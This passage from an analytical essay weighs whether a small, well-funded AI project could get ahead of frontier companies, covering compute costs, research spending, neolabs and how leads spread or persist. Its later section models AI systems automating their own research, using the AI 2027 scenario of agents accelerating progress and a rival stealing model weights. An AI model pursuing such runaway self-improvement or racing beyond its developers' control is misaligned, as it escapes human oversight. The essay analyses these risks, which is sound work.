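where L is the model's prediction error, C is training compute, 1.9 is the error that no model can remove, and A is a constant. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. If both must reach the same error, the LSTM needs more compute by a factor that grows as C^(0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is now the transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore makes the transformer's advantage about 2.4 times larger. In the experiments it rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate about 77-fold at the amounts of compute that developers used in 2017.

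Extending the curves to 2023, they arrive at a total improvement of 3,360-fold since 2012, which is roughly

352 × 3.7 × 2.6.

The transformer accounts for a factor of 352 in the total gain of 3,360. The "Chinchilla" rule, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data, accounts for a factor of 3.7, and everything else for a factor of 2.6. Because these gains multiply, their shares have to be calculated with logarithms. The two biggest changes account for log(352 × 3.7) ÷ log 3,360, or 88%, of the total.

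These totals are extrapolated from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters, and Ho points out that the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Making the gap between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller gives totals ranging from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two changes still account for most of the measured progress in these tests, so the conclusion that a few changes mattered most is better supported than the total.

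By AI Impacts' measure, a 77-fold gain equals about four years of progress at threefold a year. But the threefold trend already includes the transformer. Without it, Gundlach and colleagues' figures leave an improvement of only 9.5-fold over eleven years, or about 1.23-fold a year, and at that rate the transformer's gain equals 21 years of progress. Whether the transformer passes the ten-year test therefore depends on the trend used for comparison. The change was less dramatic for users, since the transformer initially beat the best existing systems by about two points on a standard hundred-point test of English-to-German translation.

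Progress since then looks less lumpy, at least in small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data saved a factor of 12 and better recipes a factor of 3.7. The joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. This is less than the 44-fold product of the separate gains, so these improvements overlap too. The comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so the result is compatible with one very large change before 2019. Better data came from larger scrapes of the web and better filters, which is slow work that many firms can do. Patel and Han warn that filtering may matter less for large models, because poor text harms them less.

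### What gains that grow with scale mean for a small project

The transformer was a single idea, but its benefits arrived over years, as companies trained larger models. Someone who measured frontier models every year would have seen steady progress and could easily have credited it to one new idea after another. Gundlach and colleagues show how large this error can be with a series of ever larger models that all use the same method. The method appears to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays twofold throughout.

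A small project gets much less from such an idea. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms might reduce the compute needed by only a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to better chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite related work that puts algorithmic progress at 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Over ten years these rates compound to about 58-fold and 9,500-fold, so a frontier company would gain more than a hundred times as much as a small project from the same papers.

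Mixture-of-experts models may be another example. Gundlach and colleagues count them as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

Some useful methods may also look unpromising, or even harmful, in small tests, which would favour companies that can afford large ones. The transformer's advantage, however, was already visible in small models. Its eight inventors trained their largest version in three and a half days on eight graphics chips. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight chips, though they already knew what to compare. A small team can therefore discover a very large advance. The inventors worked at Google and published the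 design in 2017, and OpenAI used it for the first GPT model within a year. To reach AGI this way, a small project would need an idea that delivers most of its gain on modest hardware. Byrnes expects a brain-like method to do this, although the transformer did not.

### Reasoning models as a test

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used "reasoning model", trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Forethought thinks this method probably produced the largest single jump in AI performance in recent years. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that it improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, though the models cost more to run. A tenfold gain equals about two years of progress at threefold a year, or one year at Ho's tenfold rate.

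The method suddenly became useful partly because ordinary models had been gradually improving. A model that never succeeds at a task can't learn it by reinforcement learning. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that by this time models had become good enough to succeed some of the time without special training. A thousand attempts have a 0.1% chance of producing any success if the model solves the problem once in a million attempts, but will almost certainly produce several if it solves the problem once in a hundred. This threshold resembles the one in Fermi's reactor, and the companies with the best ordinary models were closest to it.

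General measures of capability did not jump when o1 appeared. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, a change that began about five months before the preview of o1. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis claims in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, and that for 18 months its gains came only from post-training and from more compute for reinforcement learning. If that is right, the new method, like the transformer, was a single idea that produced gradual gains as a company spent more on it.

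In January 2025, four months after OpenAI's preview, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with comparable results on many tests, and described how it had trained the model. DeepSeek had far fewer staff than OpenAI, but it started from V3, a large model of its own. It also found that smaller models learned more by imitating R1's answers than by going through reinforcement learning themselves. This fits Forethought's view that the method probably works better at large scale, though Forethought says the evidence isn't conclusive. A small project could copy the result cheaply but would have had trouble producing it first.

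### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out unfamiliar interactive games without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%, according to its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation later reported scores of 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, in *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (both 2026). The 62.7% score comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information between a model and the games, and is the fairest figure for comparing companies.

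Percentages make this rise look more abrupt than it may have been, because a score tends to move slowly near zero and quickly in the middle of the scale. One adjustment is to divide the score by the percentage points left to 100%, which gives 0.005 in March, 0.43 in July and 1.68 in September. That ratio rose 86-fold in about four months and then 3.9-fold in six weeks, or about threefold a month in both periods. Three results from different companies are too few to establish a trend, but they show no sign of a single jump.

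The broader index stayed close to its earlier trend. Epoch AI scored GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, while the earlier trend of 14 or 15 points a year would have predicted 165 or 166. The extra point or two equals a month or two of progress. An index that combines many tests can understate a real jump in one ability, so something important may still have changed in how models learn new games. If it did, at least two companies, both at the frontier, had made substantial progress toward it within six months of the test's release.

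GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The 37-point gain required no new training run. A small team with access to somebody else's model could conceivably make a similar improvement, although nearly all the underlying ability would have come from the company that trained the model.

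## What a project still needs: compute, experiments, data, people and money

A team with a promising idea still has to test it, use it to train a full-size model, and pay its staff in the meantime. Some of what the team needs is nearly free because other people have published it, but a cluster of 100,000 chips is available only to those who can pay for it. The total cost determines whether a project with few staff can also get by with little money.

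### The price of a training run

The 2025 estimate that a human lifetime of brain activity, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, would cost $200,000 to compute implies a price of

3 × 10²³ ÷ 200,000 = 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar.

Epoch AI has estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. At the same price, that run would cost

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (1.5 × 10¹⁸) ≈ $330 million.

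This cost estimate is probably too low. Epoch AI puts the usual rent for an H100 at about $2 an hour. At that rent, the chip would have to run at 84% of its maximum speed at the precision common in training to provide 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Berg and Ho assumed 40% for a large run, which would raise the cost to about $700 million. Less precise arithmetic can double the speed and bring the cost back to about $350 million, if the model still trains well. Without that speedup, finishing in 100 days would take about 146,000 H100s.

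A small project can rent the same chips by the hour. With $10 million, it could buy about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the compute used to train GPT-4 and a seventieth of that used for Grok 4. If Byrnes is right about brain-like learning, a successful run would cost less than $30,000. The minimum cost therefore depends far more on the method than on the price of chips.

Some teams can avoid most of the cost by starting from an open-weight model. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the best open models four months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI also found that open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Starting from an open model greatly helps a team with a new way to train an existing model further or connect several models. It helps much less if the team's idea replaces the whole design, because the downloaded parameters only work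 in the old one.

The cost of the final training run also excludes staff, failed runs, experiments and the computing needed to serve users. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on serving users in 2024. A laboratory with no product avoids that expense but has no customers to fund its research.

### Experiments cost more than the final run

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth of that went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models it didn't release.

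Epoch AI based its estimate on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which makes the 2024 research bill $2 billion and the total $5 billion. It estimated the cost of the final training runs separately. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days, and the middle of those ranges gives roughly $400 million. If OpenAI spread its research costs over three years instead, the total rises to $6 billion and the final runs' share falls from 9.6% to 8%. The totals are approximate because the documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024, but no plausible correction would make the final runs the main expense.

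Two much smaller companies show a similar pattern. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, had to disclose their research computing when they joined the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those figures with the estimated cost of the models each company released:

| Company | Computing for research and development in a year | Share spent on final runs |
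|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training cost is hard to estimate. The shares also measure money, not operations, which Denain and Wu were unable to count. Final runs would take a larger share of operations, because experiments use rented chips less efficiently than a long final run does.

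MiniMax spent about a thirty-fifth as much as OpenAI, which gives a rough idea of what it costs to follow the frontier. A follower can read papers, hear rumours, study a rival's model or train on its answers. Just knowing that something works also saves money, because the follower can stop testing alternatives. Denain and Wu would therefore expect followers to spend a larger share of their budget on final training runs. MiniMax fits this and Z.ai doesn't, so the evidence is inconclusive. A small project with an original idea gets less of this help, because nobody else has found out what doesn't work.

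The first test of a new idea used to be cheap. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) added up the compute used in the original experiments for 36 pretraining innovations adopted by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and noted the speed of the hardware. The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would now cost less than $100. About half of the innovations needed no more compute than GPT-2's training, which would cost a few thousand dollars today. About half also needed no more hardware than eight H100s, which cost about $140,000 a year to rent.

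A quarter of the innovations took almost no computation to develop, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be tested without training a whole model. Some still required a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which divides a model's memory among many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Barnett concluded that governments probably couldn't slow AI research much by limiting compute alone. But his figures leave out much of what a small project would pay for, including failed experiments and most of the later work that showed an idea still helped in large models, where its value may be quite different. They also leave out the private methods of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and everything after pretraining.

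Compute requirements are rising too. Among innovations that used a measurable amount of compute, the total grew about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues, Barnett expects the typical innovation in 2028 to use 10²⁴ FLOP, on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. That would take a month and cost about $1.4 million. A team that tried 50 ideas at that price before one worked would spend $70 million, still far less than a frontier company spends on its final training run. Many of the new laboratories could afford this, but a university group could not.

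### Text, tasks and feedback

Ordinary text is the easiest kind of data to get. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and anyone can download FineWeb, a public dataset of about 15 trillion tokens that Hugging Face released in 2024. Good books are harder to obtain legally. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies, more than most small projects could pay.

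Reinforcement learning needs tasks whose results can be checked. A developer might build a copy of an online shop, tell the model to return a pair of shoes, and have a program check the shop's database for the refund. Frontier companies want a great many of these environments. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. A small project can manage with far less if it works on mathematics or programming, where a proof checker or software tests can score any number of attempts.

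In medicine or tax law, experts have to write the tasks and judge the answers. If a task takes an expert ten hours at $100 an hour, a thousand tasks cost $1 million. Anyone can buy this labour from data companies, but a supplier may become tied to a rival. After Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI in 2025, Google and OpenAI cut back their work with Scale.

User feedback is the hardest data for a project without a product to obtain. A company with millions of customers can see where its model fails at real work and which corrections people make. A rival can partly imitate the resulting model by collecting its answers. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in this way. MiniMax would learn from those exchanges how Claude replies, but not whether the replies gave customers what they needed.

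Several small projects hope to avoid the problem by making models that learn from less data. *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, published by The Decoder, reports that Flapping Airplanes, a laboratory founded by three people in their twenties, estimates that humans use data 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more efficiently than current models. The lower figure would reduce 15 trillion tokens of training data to 150 million, or about 110 million words. A child who hears 20,000 words a day hears about 130 million by the age of 18, so this estimate seems reasonable. The upper figure would leave 11 million words, which the child would hear in about a year and a half, and people keep learning for much longer. These comparisons ignore everything a child sees and touches. Such a method would also reduce the compute needed for training, unless it required much more calculation per word.

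### People

Frontier companies employ thousands of people, but eight were enough to invent the transformer. Very good researchers are the one input that even rich companies can't reliably buy. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* mentions a report that Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years. That is $62.5 million a year, about three times the annual payroll of a laboratory that pays 20 people $1 million each.

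A small project can't match such offers in cash, so it offers shares. 新浪科技's Chinese article *当估值变成招聘工具* ("When valuation becomes a recruiting tool", 2026) compares the funding of new laboratories to an auction of researchers who leave the big companies. A high valuation attracts staff, and their names then help justify a higher one. Employees with shares can still leave. Besides the founders who went back to OpenAI, Thinking Machines Lab lost another to Meta, Mint reported in January 2026.

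Flapping Airplanes tries to avoid this contest by hiring people who aren't yet famous. When it had 11 employees, one was an 18-year-old high school student. This saves money, but the team may have to learn for itself what experienced people know about training large models. AI systems may soon do more of the training work, which would help both small and large projects.

### Chips and power in late 2026

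Even the largest companies had trouble getting enough computing capacity in 2026. OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute that year, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. In May, Epoch's researchers estimated that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. By then, memory accounted for nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips, so a memory shortage could limit production even if TSMC made enough processors.

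Power takes longer to add than chips. Reuters' *Nvidia to invest $1.9 billion in SB Energy* describes an Ohio campus that SB Energy is building for OpenAI, with 4.25 gigawatts of capacity at first and up to 8 gigawatts later. SB Energy and its backer SoftBank plan to build at least 10 gigawatts of new generating capacity and spend $4.2 billion on the local grid.

A small project doesn't have to build any of this. With cooling and networking, an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, so 1,000 of them need 1.4 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial data centre can supply. Because of the shortage, a small project faces higher rents, longer waits and demands for long contracts. It also competes with very large customers such as Anthropic and Google, which both rent computing from SpaceX. But according to Epoch AI, the frontier companies still didn't use most of the world's AI compute in May 2026, so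 a small customer with money could probably find some.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, became the best-known evidence that a modest project could keep up with the frontier. The company reported that training took 2.788 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, and priced them at $2 an hour:

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million.

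DeepSeek didn't pay this $5.6 million in rent, because it used its own cluster of 2,048 chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips would have cost about $61 million. The $5.6 million covered pretraining V3, extending how much text it could handle at once, and later tuning. It excluded salaries and, according to DeepSeek, earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. If the final run took the same share of research computing as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, DeepSeek's total research computing for V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million.

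The figure is believable for what it covers. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, and V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

To do this in the reported time, the chips had to run at about 35% of their maximum speed for calculations at the usual precision, and DeepSeek did some of the work at a lower precision, which is faster. DeepSeek would not have needed hidden chips or a secret method.

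It is fairer to compare the $5.6 million for V3's final training run with another final run than with the billions that American companies were spending, as many people did. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4o, released seven months before V3, with 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. V3 performed about as well on many tests with between a third and a fifteenth as much compute, which is a large saving but much smaller than the headlines suggested.

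Newspapers also applied the $5.6 million figure to R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3. DeepSeek later put the cost of that extra training at $294,000, again excluding the research behind it. A team that downloaded V3 could in principle have repeated the extra training for about that amount.

DeepSeek drew heavily on other people's work. Barnett lists 17 innovations in V3's pretraining, of which DeepSeek developed five. He thinks even this share may be too high, because companies tend to cite their own work. The other 12 include methods from DeepSeek's competitors. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had been buying AI chips for years and could pay for research without outside investors. DeepSeek had few staff and little computing power compared with OpenAI, but it was not short of money, and it was catching up with something others had already shown to be possible.

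### The neolabs

Neolabs are trying the harder task of finding something the frontier companies don't have. In October 2026, Singh reported in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that The Economist had counted 29 neolabs founded in two years, with $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35% had a commercial product, and just over half had published any code, often as a research demonstration.

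Other counts are higher because investors define neolabs differently. Radical Ventures, which invests in them, counts more than 40 with $40 billion in funding, and 新浪科技 cites the investment firm Leonis Capital's figure of 119 with $94.3 billion since 2024. The Economist's and Leonis's lists both average about $790 million per company. A few very large funding rounds raise that average, so the typical neolab probably has much less.

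Four of them cover a fair range of methods:

| Neolab | Known staff | Money raised | Valuation | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | A "small" team, according to its co-founder | $8 billion | $32 billion | A new research direction it keeps secret |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Seven co-founders and other staff | $1.1 billion | $5 billion | Reinforcement learning |
| Recursive Superintelligence | About 20 in April 2026 | $650 million | $4.65 billion | AI that improves its own code and training |
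| Flapping Airplanes | 11 in January 2026, perhaps two dozen by October | $1.18 billion | $6 billion | Learning from far less data |

SSI's co-founder Daniel Levy described the arrangement as "a small, cracked [extremely skilled] team operates a big computer" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). SSI says its research is now worth scaling, and that Nvidia's investment will let it increase its compute tenfold within a year. Neither company announced the amount, but a person briefed on the deal said it was $5 billion (Seetharaman, 2026, *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever's AI startup, source says*).

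NVIDIA (2026) says it invested after getting "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research. Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* argues that Nvidia wouldn't have paid so much unless it was reasonably certain that the work was promising. The investment is some evidence of that, but Nvidia also sells the chips on which SSI will spend much of the money, so it can accept a lower chance of success than an investor who gets nothing back until the research works.

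Ineffable's founder, David Silver, led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind, and several of the other cofounders worked with him there on AlphaStar, a program that beat top players at the strategy game StarCraft II. In *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, Kahn (2026) reports that the company wants to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. This could reduce its dependence on human text, but every trial uses compute. A game program can play millions of matches because the rules are fixed and the score is clear. To train a general intelligence the same way, Ineffable needs simulated worlds that are as rich as real work but take little compute to run, and these may be harder to build than the learning method.

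Recursive wants to automate AI research. GV, one of its investors, says in its announcement, *Recursive Superintelligence*, that the system would run experiments, identify its own limits, write new tests and change its code. The first aim is a system with the ability of "50,000 PhDs". The Decoder's *Self-improving AI startup Recursive Superintelligence pulls in $500 million* put the team at roughly 20 people. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* noted that the company had published no concrete technical results when it came out of secrecy in May 2026. In October 2026, 虎嗅网's *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元*, a Chinese survey of companies working on self-improving AI, still found nothing from Recursive that outsiders could verify, and reported that no company had yet made the full self-improvement loop work.

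Flapping Airplanes has described some software, but not yet a model that learns like a person. UA.News' *AI startup Flapping Airplanes raises $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation* describes its "megakernel", a program that combines many operations so that a graphics chip spends less time idle. This could make experiments cheaper, but it is an engineering improvement to the use of current hardware, not evidence for the million-fold gain in learning that the founders talk about. The estimate of two dozen staff comes from Rojas (2026), *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*, which describes a laboratory with the same funding and valuation.

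All four have a great deal of money for so few staff. Recursive has raised over $30 million per person and Flapping Airplanes nearly $50 million. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, raised $1.2 billion for a newer company, Discovery Loop, when it had hired 43 people, according to the Financial Times report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*.

Most of this money goes to computing. Recursive put $410 million, about two-thirds of what it had raised, into a single contract with Amazon's cloud business, and said this was the smallest such deal it would sign (Dina, 2026, *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal*). At $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of its maximum speed, $410 million buys about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 15 times GPT-4's training compute. Thinking Machines Lab will use much more computing, at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's newest systems, according to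 Nvidia.

The neolabs still have little compute compared with the companies they hope to overtake. Recursive's multi-year contract costs less than 1% of what OpenAI committed for 2026 alone. SSI's $5 billion from Nvidia would pay for about five weeks of OpenAI's computing at the 2026 rate, though it equals everything OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. All four projects have small staffs but a lot of money. They could easily afford to discover something like the transformer, and perhaps to train a model of GPT-4's size with it. If the idea then needs a training run as large as Grok 4's, plus all the experiments before it, only SSI clearly has the funds.

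Raising that money also makes a project easier to notice. An unknown team with eight chips could work in secret, but SSI had to show its research to the company that supplies its competitors before it got the larger computer.

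## Whether one project can keep a lead

A project's lead is the time a rival needs to match what that project can do now. If a company builds AGI with a four-month lead, somebody else will probably have AGI four months later, unless the company uses that time to stop its rivals or get much further ahead. Leads between AI companies have been short so far because capability spreads quickly. People who expect one project to pull far ahead think this will change with automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI systems.

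### How capability spreads

Ideas used to spread mainly through publication. Frontier companies now keep most of their methods secret, but rivals can still learn what works from a new product, as DeepSeek did from o1.

Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge of unpublished methods and failed experiments with them, even if they take no files. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded the French company Mistral, which Fletcher and Khan connect with a "European personnel pathway". In California, where several frontier companies are based, an employer generally can't enforce a contract that forbids staff to join a competitor.

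A rival can also train its model on answers from the leader's model, as Anthropic says MiniMax did with Claude. The rival can copy much of the model's behaviour this way without learning how the leader produced it. Because the rival needs access to the model, the leader can prevent this by keeping its best system for internal use, but it would give up the income from selling that system.

Open-weight releases give rivals the whole model, and the developer can't take it back. In 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly. Frontier companies also share suppliers, so when Nvidia sells them all a better chip, they all get more computing for their money and none of them gains much on the others.

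Theft could transfer a model even faster. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second can carry in a little over two hours. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. A thief who gets the parameters can run the model immediately, but still needs chips to run many copies and skilled staff to build the next model.

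A leader can therefore close some of these channels by publishing nothing, guarding its parameters and keeping its best model to itself. It has much less control over where departing staff go, and none over what its suppliers sell to others.

### Leads measured so far

The leader on Epoch AI's capabilities index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

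Scores based on people's preferences are also close. Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports results from the Arena leaderboard, where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. On this kind of scale, a model that is d points ahead should win a share

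1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of its comparisons. Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means it should win about 53% of the time. DeepSeek, with 1,424 points, should still win 39% of its comparisons with Anthropic. But many voters ask fairly easy questions, so a large difference in research ability could be nearly invisible in these scores.

Open-weight models are also close behind. Epoch AI has put them about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Stanford HAI reports that the gap widened from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026. If those are percentages of the Arena score, they are hard to interpret because the scale has no meaningful zero. A 3.3% gap would be about 50 points, enough for the best closed model to beat the best open-weight model 57% of the time.

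These measurements cover models that companies have released, or at least let others test. A company that waits two months to release a model looks two months further behind than it is. The figures also come mostly from a period when people did nearly all of the research, so they may be a poor guide to a race between companies whose AIs do the research.

### How AI 2027 makes a lead matter

The best-known account of such a race is *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that trains its models mainly to help with its own research. Each model speeds up the development of the next.

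The scenario measures this help with a multiplier for algorithmic progress. At a multiplier of 1.5, researchers using AI make as much progress in one week as they would in a week and a half without it. OpenBrain's Agent-1 reaches that level, and Agent-2 raises the multiplier to about 3. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for its own research instead of selling it.

The next model, Agent-3, is an excellent programmer. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which together produce as much as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Yet the multiplier on algorithmic progress rises only to about 4, because programming is just one part of the work. The company still has to choose good experiments and wait for chips to run them. Agent-4 is a better researcher than any human and gets more out of each experiment. With several hundred thousand copies running, algorithmic progress becomes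 about 50 times faster, or roughly a year's worth every week.

In the scenario, a Chinese company, DeepCent, steals Agent-2 and, despite having much less computing power, is only about two months behind OpenBrain late in the story. That lead is no longer than real leads have been, and at the usual pace of research it wouldn't matter much. It becomes dangerous because algorithmic progress is 50 times faster than usual, so two months equals 100 months, or more than eight years, of ordinary progress.

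The most questionable step is from Agent-3 to Agent-4. The multiplier rises more than tenfold within months, but the supply of chips can't grow nearly that fast. The AI researchers would therefore have to learn much more from the same amount of computing, and the scenario assumes that good judgement can replace many of their experiments.

### When feedback sustains itself

Making research 2 or 4 times faster doesn't by itself produce a runaway lead. Research may speed up when new tools arrive and then continue at the new pace. For the pace to keep rising without more staff or chips, each improvement has to make the next one come sooner.

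Let A be the level of a company's software, measured by how much it can do with a fixed amount of computing. Suppose that

dA/dt = k × A^r,

where k is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, k × A^(r−1). The number r is the percentage by which monthly improvement rises when the software itself gets 1% better. When A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(r−1), so the following doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows down, even though the AI is still helping.

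Starting with a doubling that takes four months, the equation gives these results:

| r | Each doubling takes | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times as long as the last | 26 months | 121 months |
| 1.0 | As long as the last | 4 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long as the last | 1.1 months | 23 months |

Ten doublings improve the software about a thousandfold. That takes two years at r = 1.2 and ten years at r = 0.7. If r stayed at 1.2, the doublings would get so short that infinitely many would fit into 31 months, which is impossible for any real system. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S-shape, but nobody knows when those frictions will start to matter.

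Cunningham and colleagues call r the total elasticity and divide it into two parts. One is the effect of existing software on further discoveries when the amount of research stays the same. Economists have found this to be well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, because researchers find the easy improvements first. The other part is the effect of more capable AI researchers. (Some writers define r differently, as the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles. That version also has its threshold at 1, but gives somewhat different speeds.)

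A fixed supply of computing for experiments can lower r by reducing the value of better researchers. Suppose existing software contributes 0.2 and AI researchers contribute 1, so r = 1.2. Now suppose research also requires experiments:

research effort = (AI labour)^0.5 × (experimental compute)^0.5.

If experimental compute stays fixed, doubling the AI labour multiplies research effort by only 2^0.5, an increase of about 41%. The contribution from AI researchers falls from 1 to 0.5, and r falls to 0.7. With the same AI system, progress would then slow down when it could otherwise have sped up.

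It is unclear how much a shortage of experiments would slow real research. Cunningham and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily AI companies can replace computing with labour. The results were inconclusive. Better software can reduce the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. This helps less if useful experiments have to become larger as models grow.

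Algorithms that work best at large scale create another limit. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues consider a model in which

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where T is training compute. With T = 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. If real methods behave even partly like this, a small project could automate its research and still be unable to use many of the improvements it discovered.

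AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the training process. Progress would then speed up until the other parts became the bottleneck, as in Erdil's argument about the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary accelerations "growth spurts". A company could take a large lead during one and then lose it while waiting for people, or a better AI, to improve the other parts.

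### What four months would be worth

If software doubles every four months, a company with a four-month lead is ahead by a factor of 2. If it doubles every month, the same lead is four doublings, or a factor of 16.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a score on Epoch AI's index rises by about 6.5 × ln(x) points when effective compute grows by a factor of x. A factor of 2 would therefore add about 4.5 points, and a factor of 16 about 18. GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points more than GPT-5, so at that pace a company four months behind would have the equivalent of GPT-5 while the leader had something like GPT-6 Astra.

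This example assumes that the rival follows the same path four months later. If the rival's software instead keeps doubling every four months, the lead also grows when measured in months. Suppose the leader starts one doubling ahead, a four-month lead, and its software then doubles every month. After four months, the leader has made four more doublings and the rival one, so the gap is four doublings. The rival would need another 16 months to reach the leader's level at that point.

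Copying would reduce the gap. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival recovers a quarter of the gap, counted in doublings, each month by reading papers, hiring staff and imitating the leader's products. The leader gains 0.75 doublings a month from its faster research, and copying cancels this once the gap reaches

0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 doublings,

or a factor of 8. If secrecy reduces copying to a twentieth of the gap each month, the balance is at 15 doublings, or a factor of about 33,000. Secrecy can therefore matter as much as speed. If the leader keeps accelerating, the gap never settles, because each month's gain is bigger than the last.

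Revenue can also help a leading company keep its lead. A company with a better model earns more and can spend more on chips and data, which improve the next model. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this feedback is already happening inside individual AI companies. It is slower than improving software, since a company has to find customers and wait for data centres. It also helps any other company with growing revenue, so it favours the leader only if the leader's revenue grows faster.

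### How much AI was doing by late 2026

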